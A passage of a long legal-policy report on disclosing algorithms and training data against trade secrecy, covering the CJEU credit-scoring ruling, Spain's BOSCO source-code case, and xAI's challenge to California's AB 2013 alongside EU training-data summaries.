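A lawful explanation could list the four facts and state that Anna scored 52 when the operator wanted 60. It could add that she would have scored 68 with no missed payment, or 61 with at least a year at her address, and that smaller debts alone would have brought her only to 58. Anna could act on this. If she moved 14 months ago and Calder's register is out of date, she would know that the operator refused her because of the mistake.

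Calder could keep secret the weights, the values it gives to other records, how it chose both, and everyone else's scores. Its explanations would still reveal some of this. Anna learns that one missed payment lowered her score by 16 points, and because each factor has only a few possible values, a handful of applicants could reconstruct the whole scoring table by pooling such explanations. Calder could reduce this risk by telling Anna only which changes would have got her accepted, which seems compatible with the judges' suggestion.

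Suppose that Calder told Anna, as Dun & Bradstreet told CK, that all the factors counted equally. Her score would then be the average of 60, 20, 60 and 100, which is exactly 60, and the operator should have accepted her. Anna can't calculate this because she doesn't know the four values. An official who had the table would quickly spot the contradiction.

### Who gets to see the secret

The GDPR's preamble says that access to personal data should not harm trade secrets, but that companies should not use this as a reason to refuse all information. The CJEU turned this into a procedure adapted from its earlier case law on personal data in court proceedings. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The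 GDPR binds the authority's staff to professional secrecy. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, so a company could first send the judge the list of scores that the expert wanted for CK.

In Anna's case, the authority might find that Calder's explanation matched the table and give her nothing more. If the explanation was misleading, the authority might order Calder to correct it or to tell her roughly how much each factor counts.

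Austria's data protection act excluded access, as a rule, wherever disclosure would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that a member state cannot fix the result in advance, because EU law requires weighing access against secrecy in each case. National laws may restrict the right of access, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. Under the Austrian rule, a minor secret could defeat a request about a decision with serious consequences without anyone weighing the two. By the same logic, a national rule that always ranked access above secrecy would probably be unlawful too.

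The Vienna judges had also asked what rights a person must have when a court sees information that she does not, but the CJEU did not list any. In lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, EU rules let a judge limit who sees the evidence but require access for at least one person from each side and their lawyers. CK has no such guarantee, and she could lose because of evidence that neither she nor her lawyer has seen. A court-appointed expert would help, though she would not choose the expert.

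The CJEU interprets EU law but leaves national judges to decide the dispute itself (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025), so the case returned to Vienna more than five years after CK won her first judgment. The ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar issue. CDBF thinks it could shape the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which covers decisions made with high-risk systems, and expects Swiss courts to interpret their own law in much the same way.

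Thomas Margoni and Leona King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, propose extending the approach to companies that develop general-purpose AI models. These companies would have to justify each claim of secrecy. The EU's AI Office or a national authority would check the claim and give a reasoned decision, which the company could challenge in court. Even if the claim succeeded, the company would still have to publish a basic, intelligible account.

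They find a precedent in public procurement. In *Antea Polska* (2022), the CJEU held that a public buyer must make a bidder substantiate any claim that information is a trade secret and, where possible, must still release the essential content in a neutral form. A similar duty in Texas would have helped the Houston teachers, whose school district accepted the vendor's secrecy claim without question.

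Margoni and King also infer a presumption in favour of transparency, which a company could rebut only by proving that secrecy is necessary. This goes further than the judges, who banned blanket refusals but otherwise left the outcome of the balancing open.

### Three ways to reconcile secrecy with disclosure

CK wanted to understand one decision about herself. Journalists, researchers and voters want to know how a system treats people in general, and Article 15 gives them no right to that information. Perry Keller and Tanya Aplin (2026) address this wider question in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, where they examine the proposal to exclude information of significant public interest from trade secret protection. They expect such exclusions to be uncertain, ineffective and too broad.

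A narrow exclusion has advantages. Once legislators have drafted it, nobody has to examine each system separately, and if it allows publication, journalists benefit as much as applicants. Idaho's statute on pretrial risk tools shows that the boundary can be clear, since it applies to a single kind of tool.

Keller and Aplin's objection is much stronger against a broad exclusion. If a law removed protection from any credit score "of significant public interest", companies would go to court over what the phrase covers. Calder's rivals would get its weights, and Anna would get a table when she needed to know about only four facts. In the United States, trade secrets count as property, so companies could also bring a constitutional challenge against a law that forced them to publish, as a 2025 Lawfare article explains.

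The CJEU's method, confidential inspection, gives companies more certainty because they know that competitors will not see the material. *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox*, a US law review article, is named after the difficulty of telling whether a secret deserves protection without first revealing it. Confidential inspection eases this difficulty because the company reveals the secret only to an official or judge.

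The burden falls mainly on the authorities, which need staff who can understand the models. Margoni and King warn that a shortage of such staff could become the bottleneck. The wider public gains little, because it learns at most that an official was satisfied. A contributor to Oxford Law Blogs (2025) complains that the AI Act fails to distinguish disclosure to regulators from disclosure to the public, although the danger of reverse engineering comes mainly from public disclosure. Margoni and King read the Act more favourably. In their view, it obliges authorities to keep the secrets they receive confidential, but doesn't release companies from handing them over or from publishing what the Act requires.

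The remaining option is for a judge or authority to examine the contested material and decide, case by case, whether the public would gain more from its release than the company would lose. This builds on confidential inspection, but in CK's case the CJEU weighed her rights against the company's and did not consider the public's interest separately. If that interest counted too, an authority might order Calder to publish how often it rejects young applicants but let it keep the weights secret.

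Such orders could be very valuable to people outside the case, but they are slow and hard to predict. Authorities must examine each request separately, and a company can't know in advance what it will have to reveal. That uncertainty should shrink as decided cases provide more guidance. The delay is harder to fix, and few newspapers could wait as long as CK did.

Keller and Aplin prefer involving third parties and appointing stewards who act in the public interest. According to Margoni and King, an earlier version of Keller and Aplin's paper recommended placing independent bodies between companies claiming secrecy and people seeking information. Disclosure would depend on its purpose and audience. The EU already has a similar arrangement for online platforms, where approved researchers can get data that the public cannot.

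In Calder's case, a university group could inspect the weights and a large sample of scores, then publish its findings on whether the score treats some groups worse than others. Anna cannot see such a pattern in her own explanation, and an authority handling only her complaint has no reason to look for it. Calder would also know in advance who would see its secrets. But somebody would have to pay the group and protect its independence, and its findings would be hard to check. Readers would have to trust the people who had seen the weights, whereas anyone can recalculate ProPublica's percentages for COMPAS from the counts it published.

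## BOSCO: a watchdog asks Spain for source code

CK could demand an explanation because the score was about her, but Civio, a Madrid non-profit that monitors public institutions, wanted to know how a government program treated everyone. The program, BOSCO, determines which households get a discount on their electricity bills. Civio requested its source code under Spain's freedom of information law. For seven years the government refused to release the code, partly on grounds of copyright, although the administration had created the program itself. In *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) ordered the government to release it.

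### How BOSCO decides

The discount, known as the *bono social*, is a measure against energy poverty. In 2018 it took 25% or 40% off the bill, according to the Spanish market regulator (CNMC, 2018). The government had changed the conditions in 2017, and existing recipients had to apply again. Households apply to their electricity supplier. *El Gobierno pone en marcha la aplicación informática del bono social* (Ministerio de Energía, Turismo y Agenda Digital, 2017), the press release that announced BOSCO, explains that suppliers could now check applicants through the ministry without asking them for tax data.

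The supplier enters the details of the applicant and the other members of the household. BOSCO checks them against government databases, including those of the tax agency and social security, and returns a green or a red flag, which the supplier must follow. BOSCO gives a reason only when it cannot complete the check, so neither the supplier nor the applicant is told why an application was refused.

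Much of the check is arithmetic. The examples in MITECO's *Preguntas frecuentes*, a guide from the ministry now responsible for the discount, fit this formula for a household's yearly income limit:

limit = €8,400 × (1.5 + 0.3a + 0.5c + s)

Here a is the number of adults after the first, c is the number of children, and s is 1 if the household has a special circumstance, such as a member with a recognised disability of at least 33%, and 0 otherwise. Two adults with two children can therefore have an income of up to €8,400 × 2.8 = €23,520.

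Some people qualify even if their income is above the limit. The Free Software Foundation Europe's *The social value of the freedom to study source code* describes a retired widow who was entitled to the discount on that basis but whom BOSCO automatically refused. Suppose she lived alone on €13,000 a year, when the limit for one person is €12,600. A program that checked her income first and stopped there would refuse her, while one that checked her pension first would accept her, even if both contained the correct formula. The ministry's program may have gone wrong in some other way, but this kind of mistake is easy to make and hard to see from outside.

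### The wrong refusals

In 2018 Civio and CNMC put a calculator online that showed people whether they were entitled to the discount and filled in the forms for them. It applied the regulations independently of BOSCO, so applicants could compare the two results. Some people who were refused the discount despite being entitled to it under the rules contacted Civio.

Civio then obtained some of BOSCO's design documents and used them to show that the program itself was at fault. It told the Supreme Court that BOSCO refused widows who qualified and asked large families for a form of consent that the regulations did not require. Civio had reported the errors it found to the government so that they could be fixed.

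The number of people affected is unclear. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) counted 1.1 million recipients out of 5.5 million people who might have qualified. The previous government had expected 2.5 million. *Spain*, by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies automated decisions, reports more than half a million rejections. It adds that many people may never have applied, because they had not heard of the discount or the paperwork put them off. Some of the rejections were surely correct, but without access to the software, nobody outside the government could tell how many were wrong.

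The government's lawyers argued that anyone BOSCO wrongly refused could complain and prove they met the conditions. But a person earning less than €940 a month stood to save only €85 a year, AlgorithmWatch calculates, and few people on that income would go to court for it.

### Seven years of refusals

In September 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, its test results, its source code and anything else that would show how it worked. The ministry did not reply, which counts as a refusal under Spanish law. Civio complained to the Transparency Council, the authority that handles such disputes. The ministry told the Council that source code was not public information, because a program was neither "contents" nor a document. It also argued that someone could use the code to replicate the application.

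In February 2019 the Council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code. It dismissed the ministry's barely explained security arguments but accepted that intellectual property protected the code. The ministry then gave Civio a functional analysis, which describes what the program is meant to do, and a set of test cases.

Civio sued for the rest. In December 2021 a court in Madrid ruled that the two documents were enough to check the system. It also reasoned that an administrative body made each decision and used BOSCO only as a tool. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with how the discount works, because no official looks at the application before the supplier receives the flag. The court also accepted the security arguments, which an official's technical report now supported. The National Court upheld the ruling in April 2024. According to Civio's *The Spanish National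 Court again rejects opening the source code*, the two courts ordered Civio to pay €3,500 in costs.

The Transparency Council came to favour access to public algorithms and withdrew from the case before the Supreme Court heard it. Carme Artigas, then the government's own secretary of state for artificial intelligence, had said publicly that opening BOSCO's code would not harm data protection or intellectual property.

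### Copyright in a program the state wrote

Spanish law excludes legislation and official acts from copyright, and Civio first argued that this exclusion covered BOSCO because the program was in effect the regulation that the state applied to each household. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that BOSCO only checks conditions set by the regulations, so it is an ordinary computer program and its source code is protected by copyright. Civio accepted this at the hearing.

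It won on this point anyway, because Spain's transparency act treats intellectual property as a possible reason for refusing access, which officials must weigh against the public interest in each case. The judges observed that copyright exists to reward creators, help them recover their costs and encourage further work. They held that these aims are much weaker when a public body has written the program itself to meet a legal requirement, for a public purpose and largely outside the market. The risk that somebody would exploit the code without permission could not by itself justify a refusal.

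It is hard to see how copyright gave the ministry any incentive to build BOSCO. The ministry had to build it to apply the new conditions, public money paid for it, and no competitor could sell a rival version, since only the ministry's flag determines who gets the discount. A pirated copy would be of little use without access to the state's databases. The incentive argument is stronger when a government hopes to license software to other public bodies and recover part of the cost, although Spanish law already encourages administrations to share their applications.

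Even then, copyright restricts copying but does not require secrecy. Novelists keep their copyright after publication, and the ministry could likewise have released the code and sued any company that sold it. Instead, it used copyright to keep the code secret without having to show that the code met the legal test for a trade secret.

### The security argument

The state's security argument was more serious. A senior official responsible for the ministry's computer systems warned that attackers could study the code for a "zero-day" flaw, one the defenders do not yet know about. The official said they might then see records of people's incomes, disabilities or status as victims of gender violence, or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre advised that releasing source code makes the vulnerabilities of any application more severe.

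In this type of appeal the Supreme Court could not reopen the facts, so it accepted that the risk existed, but it objected that the lower court had never weighed it against the public interest. If a danger common to all programs were enough to justify refusal, nobody could ever obtain any program's code. The judges added that designers can usually foresee such risks and guard against them, and that outside readers may find flaws early enough for the state to correct them. The government itself had published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app, while it was fighting Civio in court.

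Radar COVID is a limited comparison because BOSCO is connected to far more sensitive databases. But the ministry never identified a specific weakness in BOSCO, and the judges concluded that it had not described the risks well enough. The ministry could also have protected the connections to other databases without hiding the rules. Spanish law provides for partial access when only some of the information is sensitive, and at the hearing Civio offered, as a fallback, to accept only the part of the code that makes the decision, which would not need to contain passwords or network addresses.

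The judges supported disclosure, stressing that BOSCO decides automatically and gives no reasons, so a single error has a "multiplier effect". They also noted that Spain had no independent authority to check such programs. The functional analysis did not satisfy them, because nobody can verify from a description that the program follows the regulations exactly. The coding errors in the DNA program STRmix support this point.

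### Vendor-owned and machine-learned systems

The judges suggested precautions that could reduce any harm to the state's copyright. An administration could forbid the recipient to distribute the code or use it for other purposes, require a signed undertaking, or impose a duty of confidentiality. The order to hand over BOSCO's code contains no such conditions. If the ministry added them, the result would resemble confidential inspection, except that a watchdog would carry it out, and readers would again have to trust the findings.

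Spanish law lets anyone request public information without giving a reason, but the judges also gave weight to Civio's role as a "social watchdog", a concept they took from the European Court of Human Rights. A software company that wanted to reuse the code would probably have a weaker case.

The ruling is less useful against vendors. The judges gave the copyright less weight because the state owned it, whereas a company could argue that its livelihood depends on the code. The transparency act also lists economic and commercial interests as a separate reason for refusing access. But the public's interest in checking the program is the same whoever wrote it, so the outcome would depend on how a court weighed that interest against the company's. The act covers information that a public body holds, including information it has acquired, but an agency that buys a service running on the vendor's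 computers may hold no code to release. The Houston school district benefited from being in that position.

This gap matters more as governments buy more of their AI. El Salto's *Casi la mitad de los algoritmos del Gobierno Vasco usan Microsoft* (2026) found that eight of the 17 systems in the Basque government's official register use Microsoft or OpenAI technology. It found no evidence that any of the 17 had been audited. The register omits the systems that the Basque police use to score risks and analyse recordings.

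BOSCO's programmers translated regulations into code, so a reader can compare the two. A machine-learned model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights. The Supreme Court treated software as public information whatever its format, and by that reasoning a file of weights on a ministry's server should count too. But an outsider who obtained the weights of a model that matches workers with jobs would have no regulation to compare them with. Running the model on many invented applicants to see whom it favours would be more useful, though this requires a working copy and some knowledge of the data.

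### French and Italian rules

France's Digital Republic Law of 2016 lists source code among the administrative documents that people can request. Public bodies must also tell people when an algorithm has contributed to a decision about them, and explain its main rules on request. In 2018 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, ruled that officials may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm whose principles they cannot disclose, or on one that can revise its own rules without human control.

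The French approach therefore places some limits on learned systems, which the Spanish judges did not need to consider. It still depends on compliance and is subject to exceptions, including one for the security of information systems. FSFE notes that French courts have blocked access to code since the law came into force.

In Italy, judges developed the rules through disputes over software that the education ministry used to assign teachers to schools. In 2017 a Rome court ordered the ministry to give a teachers' union the source code. In 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, held that people must be able to know how an algorithm used for public decisions was designed, which data it uses and what priorities it follows. It also required that a human be able to check and correct the decision. The court reasoned that companies could not claim confidentiality because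 they accept the need for transparency when they supply tools for public authorities to use.

The Italian principle would settle many disputes over vendor-owned code in the public's favour. It is also fairer to vendors than it looks, provided governments state the condition before companies bid. A company whose existing contract promises secrecy would have more reason to complain.

The law can be much less favourable elsewhere in Europe. FSFE reports that one of its Dutch volunteers asked for the code of an app that streams parliamentary debates, and lost in court.

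### Gaming the rules, and code that few people can read

Katyal's worry about secret scores, that people will game a method once they know it, hardly applies to BOSCO, because the conditions are in published regulations and the program takes incomes from official records. Applicants could learn something new from the code only where it departs from the law, and they ought to know about any such departure. A program that selects benefit claims for investigation is different, because a fraudster who knew which patterns attract attention could avoid them. Spain's transparency act has separate exceptions for preventing offences and for inspections. In BOSCO's case the government invoked the one for inspections, but the judges rejected it because nobody had explained why it applied.

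Few of the people who apply for the discount could read BOSCO's code, but they do not need to, as long as someone who can read it is free to look and has a reason to. Because the program applies the same rules to everyone, one reader who finds an error can help thousands of households. Civio could, for example, run many invented households through both its own calculator and BOSCO, then check each case where the answers differ against the regulations to see which was wrong. If it published the households and the answers, people who cannot program could check the disputed cases themselves.

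Civio found errors with a calculator, complaints from applicants and the design documents, but the code would also reveal errors that affect people who simply accepted the red flag. Complaints come only from people who suspect a mistake, and design documents show what the programmers were supposed to write, not necessarily what they wrote.

### After the judgment

At the end of 2025, the ministry had still not handed over the code, according to Civio's management report for that year. Civio made enforcing the judgment one of its aims for 2026. Nobody had yet been able to use the judgment to check BOSCO for errors beyond those Civio had already reported. Such delays are common in Spain. Civio counted 1,266 cases between 2015 and March 2025 in which public bodies had not complied with transparency rulings, 324 of them in central government.

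In Galicia, north-western Spain, Civio has asked for the model behind an AI system that the regional government uses to match unemployed people with job offers. *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (Civio, 2026) reports that the government and the region's transparency commission are opposing Civio's appeal to the Galician high court. They argue that publication would cost them their "return on investment" and cite unspecified security problems.

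The Supreme Court has already rejected unspecified security risks as a sufficient reason to withhold source code. The investment argument deserves a closer look if Galicia does plan to sell or license the system, since the court discounted the state's copyright partly because BOSCO was not a market product. A public employment service would still have to explain why recovering its costs matters more than letting unemployed people learn how it chooses jobs for them.

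## xAI v. Bonta: may a state require summaries of training data?

Civio had to request BOSCO's code and then sue for it. A California law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), requires private companies to publish, without being asked, a summary of the data used to train their generative AI systems, which produce text, images, sound or video. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, three days before the requirement began on 1 January 2026. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without payment, forces it to speak and is too vague to follow. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March, and xAI appealed.

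### Who must publish, and what

The law covers any generative system released on or after 1 January 2022 that Californians can use, free or paid. The main duty is in the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 3111*, which requires the developer to post documentation on its own website before each new release or substantial modification. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the law has no size threshold and no general exemption for open-weight models. The law firm Goodwin (2026) advises companies that materially modify someone else's model to check whether the law applies to them too.

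The documentation must include a "high-level summary" that covers twelve topics. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the list from the March ruling. Developers must give the sources or owners of their datasets, and state whether the datasets were bought or licensed and whether they contain anything under copyright, trademark or patent. They must give the number of data points, which can be a range, and the types, and state whether the data include personal information or aggregate consumer information. They must explain how the datasets serve the system's purpose, and state whether and why they cleaned or processed the data and whether they used synthetic (software-generated) data. They must also state when they collected the data and when they first used them.

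The law exempts systems used only for security and integrity, systems used only for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. It has no exemption for trade secrets.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that the law has no penalty of its own, so the attorney general would probably rely on California's Unfair Competition Law. That law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, a small amount for a large developer unless a court counted many separate violations. As of January 2026, the attorney general had not issued guidance or taken action against anyone, although the state's justice department has asked for money to monitor compliance.

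### What the companies posted

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in five short paragraphs. OpenAI lists its sources as public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It puts the size at "trillions of tokens" (the fragments into which a model divides its input) and acknowledges that some of the data may be personal or under copyright. It names no dataset, website or partner. OpenAI gives 2021 as the year it first used its datasets, although it released the language model GPT-3 in 2020. The date presumably refers only to the systems the law covers.

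Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, posted a summary that Sokhansanj also found general, though less so than OpenAI's. In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston noticed headings and labelled bullet points like those Claude tends to produce, and concluded that Anthropic and its peers were not taking the law seriously. A summary written by Claude could still be accurate. xAI posted its summary the day after it sued. According to Popular AI, that summary lists broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material.

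An illustrator who suspects that Grok learned from her drawings therefore finds out very little. She can learn that these companies use public web material and, from OpenAI, that some of it may be under copyright, but not whether her drawings are included or whether the company got them from her website or from a pirated collection. These broad categories don't help her choose between products either, since companies that gather very different data could all describe it in the same words.

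### Does disclosure take property?

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its methods for cleaning them. In its example, many developers train on court websites, but one that also thought of using Justia, a legal information site, might get a better model. A rival who learned this could simply add Justia.

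In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), the Center for AI and Digital Policy objects that xAI is claiming as its own the personal data, commercial information and copyrighted works it obtained from other people. The complaint has moral force, and it resembles Pistor's account of firms that treat personal data as belonging to nobody. But it does not answer xAI's legal claim, because a choice of sources can be secret even if every source is public.

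The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). To sell pesticides in the United States, Monsanto had to submit test data to the Environmental Protection Agency, and a 1978 law let the agency publish the health and safety results. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Whether disclosure took that property depended largely on whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy, meaning it had invested with good reason to think the government would keep the data confidential.

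Monsanto's claim depended on when it had submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the pesticide statute promised confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so Monsanto could claim compensation if the agency disclosed data from those years. It had no claim for data submitted after 1978, because it knew then that the agency might publish them. It also had no claim for data from before 1972, because the general law on trade secrets contained no explicit promise of confidentiality. The Court did not block the law, since Monsanto could sue the federal government for compensation afterwards. xAI wants an injunction because California provides no way to compensate it.

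xAI argues that it began developing models in spring 2023, before any legislator had introduced AB 2013, and relied on state and federal trade secret law. That puts it closer to Monsanto before 1972 than to Monsanto under the express promise. Its position is also weaker for newer models. California enacted the law in September 2024, and xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025 and Grok-4 that July. It has a better argument about Grok-1, which came out in November 2023. The state can describe disclosure as a condition of doing business in California, but a company cannot now decide not to have released a model three years ago.

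*xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) describes the other factors that courts weigh, which come from a 1978 case about New York's Grand Central Terminal. They are the economic damage to the owner and the character of the government's action, including its public purpose. Hattingh doubts that a high-level summary would do much damage. A developer with a clever method for filtering data can say that it filters data without explaining how.

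xAI also makes a bolder claim, that forced publication is a taking in itself, whatever it expected, much as if the state had seized land for a road. Hattingh knows of nobody who has won that argument over a trade secret. One difficulty is that the state would not acquire the secret in the way it acquires land, because publication destroys it.

The closest precedent for xAI is a 2002 ruling in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law on tobacco ingredients. That law made companies list each brand's additives in order of quantity, and such a list is much closer to a recipe than the phrase "publicly available data" is.

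On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal ruled that xAI had not identified a trade secret precisely enough, so he did not need to decide most of the issues above. According to PPC Land (2026), xAI conceded in its complaint that many developers' datasets overlap and argued that the differences matter, but did not allege that its own datasets were unique, unusually large or cleaned in a distinctive way. Bernal accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI could still use sealed evidence to identify its secrets more precisely.

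### The history of trade secrets and public disclosure

xAI's lawyers open their motion with the claim that states have protected trade secrets for as long as companies have been innovating. Amy Kapczynski, the law professor who wrote the review of Zuboff's book, disputes this kind of history in her work on the public side of trade secret law. She argues that trade secrets did not traditionally bar the state from disclosing information that the public needed. In *Corn Products Refining Co. v. Eddy* (1919), for example, the Supreme Court upheld a Kansas rule that made a syrup company print its ingredients and their proportions on the label. The company's secrecy had to give way to the state's power to ensure fair dealing. The justices cited that case in *Monsanto*.

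Hattingh similarly points out that California already requires disclosures about cleaning products, cookware, menstrual products and pesticides. He adds that nobody could have relied on a tradition of protecting summaries of AI training data, because there was none. This history helps California but doesn't settle the case. *Monsanto* remains the law, and a syrup label tells buyers about something they are going to eat, while xAI denies that its summaries would be useful in the same way.

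### Does disclosure compel speech?

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, including a right not to state facts. How much protection a company gets depends on which test a court applies. Under strict scrutiny, the state needs a compelling interest and a rule that fits it closely, and it usually loses. Under the *Central Hudson* test for commercial speech, the state must show that the rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

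The test most favorable to governments comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to disclose this. Under the test, governments may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product or service if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

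xAI wants strict scrutiny. It relies on *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which another of Musk's companies persuaded the Ninth Circuit that California could not require social media firms to report on their content moderation policies. xAI also contends that the exemptions favour some viewpoints, and that the state wants to expose "bias" in order to influence what models produce.

Bernal replied that the language about bias came from a trade union federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the law itself regulates outputs. The required information also seems less contentious than a platform's views on which posts are hateful. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes Bonta calling this information "classic commercial speech" because it helps people choose between products.

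Bernal agreed that the law probably regulates commercial speech. He was inclined to think it would pass the *Zauderer* test, but the Supreme Court has rarely applied that test outside misleading advertising, so he used *Central Hudson*. He gave the example of a consumer who wants to know whether a model was trained on medical data before relying on it, and thought it "strains credulity" that no consumer could use such information. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, because evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use or that the law requires more than it needs to.

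OpenAI's California summary would not help Bernal's consumer, because it does not mention medical data. If California accepts summaries like that one, xAI can argue that the law does not directly advance any state interest. Requiring more detail would strengthen xAI's trade secret claim.

Outside groups have tried to strengthen the case for disclosure. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, compare the summary to an ingredient label and mention parents who want to know whether a chatbot was trained on datasets known to contain child sexual abuse images. Hattingh adds that the data can be relevant to people other than customers, such as researchers, who could check for "contamination". This occurs when a test's questions were already in the training data, so a high score may reflect memory rather than skill. He also notes that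 some risks become apparent only after publication, as when scientists learn that a listed ingredient is toxic.

These arguments are strong reasons to disclose training data, but they support more detailed disclosure than any company has posted under the law. Readers cannot detect contamination from a sentence about "publicly available data". Hattingh concedes that disclosure to regulators could meet some of the public's needs.

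The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) takes California's side, although the institute exists to defend free speech. Its lawyers argue that courts should apply only relaxed review to rules that help accurate commercial information circulate. Sokhansanj warns that xAI's narrower reading of *Zauderer* could also endanger financial, environmental and health disclosures. Simpson (2026) reports in *xAI v. Bonta* that xAI has already sued Colorado over its AI law.

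### 100 words or 100 pages

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it requires. xAI's lawyers argue that the legislature did not define "dataset" or "data point", and that a company cannot know whether its summary should be "100 words or 100 pages". They ask whether "yes" sufficiently answers the question about copyright. They also point out that the law refers to data used to train a system in one place and data used in its development in another, and that the second could be a much larger set.

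Bernal noted that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint. He added that a list of topics is not vague just because it is not exhaustive. He put off the question of how training differs from development until the parties could present evidence about industry usage.

Even if the law is clear enough to be constitutional, how much detail it requires is still unsettled. "The sources or owners of the datasets" might mean a list of names or broad groups such as "public websites and partners". If the law requires names, OpenAI has probably broken it and xAI could have to reveal secrets. If broad groups are enough, xAI's existing summary probably complies and its secrets are safe, but the public learns very little. The state has not said which reading it prefers. It also refused to rule out action against xAI, which gave the company standing to sue.

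### The appeal

The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. California's lawyers had argued in writing that xAI had still not identified a single trade secret it would have to publish. xAI replied that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals which data to collect. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information would end. Popular AI reported that the judges had not published a decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused the case in his court until they do, and the law remains in force in the meantime. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so even a win for California would not end the case.

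A ruling of 9 November 2026 may indicate which disclosure rules the Ninth Circuit will allow. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the court let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, but blocked for now the rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. Most of AB 2013's topics also concern plain facts about a developer's own conduct, such as when it collected data. A different panel could view them differently, though, and the topic on how datasets serve a system's purpose requires more judgement.

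### Letting companies redact

Another California law, SB 53, avoids much of this dispute. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but lets them redact trade secrets. A company must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. The state must also leave trade secrets out of its own public reports. Sokhansanj calls these provisions a safety valve that reduces the risk of takings claims.

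The disadvantage is that the company decides what to black out. The CJEU would not let Dun & Bradstreet do that, because an authority or court must first examine the alleged secret. SB 53 does not require an official to approve redactions before publication, although its five-year rule preserves the evidence for a later investigation.

Redaction also works better for some subjects than others. A company can redact a few technical details from a safety plan and still show readers which dangers it tests for. xAI, however, claims secrecy over the sources, sizes and cleaning of its datasets, so a right to redact could let it remove most of an AB 2013 summary.

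### The European form

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission's template for the summary has tick boxes and size bands, which remove most of the uncertainty about length. Providers must answer separately about public datasets, licensed data, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data.

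OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) allows a direct comparison with what the same company posted in California.

| | California summary | EU summary for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All OpenAI's systems | One model and its later releases |
| Datasets named | None | Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages |
| Size | "Trillions of tokens" across all media | Over 10 trillion tokens of text, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each of audio and video |
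| Websites | Not described | Categories such as legal, academic and "community" sites |
| Synthetic data | Used | Used, from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and other models it does not name |
| Start of collection | About 2018 | About March 2013 for crawled data |

The European summary is clearly better, and OpenAI filled it in without revealing anything that looks like a recipe. OpenAI also disclosed that it uses a US government list of piracy sites to help decide which websites to exclude. But the form asks for the most relevant domain names, and OpenAI's answer lists none. The instructions the Commission published in 2025 asked large providers for the top 10% of domains by the amount of content scraped. An illustrator still cannot check whether her website is among them.

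The two starting dates also conflict, and neither summary explains why. OpenAI did not exist in 2013, so the earlier date may be the date of material that others had archived. Because the summaries are public, anyone can notice the discrepancy and ask about it.

OpenAI appears to have responded to the prospect of penalties. New models had needed a summary since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, three months after the company published the model's safety documentation. The first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), also for an existing model, is dated 30 July. The summary for GPT-6 Astra was ready on 2 September, the day before the model's release. One company's dates are limited evidence, but they suggest that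 California's uncertain penalties matter as much as its loose wording.

### Lists of individual works

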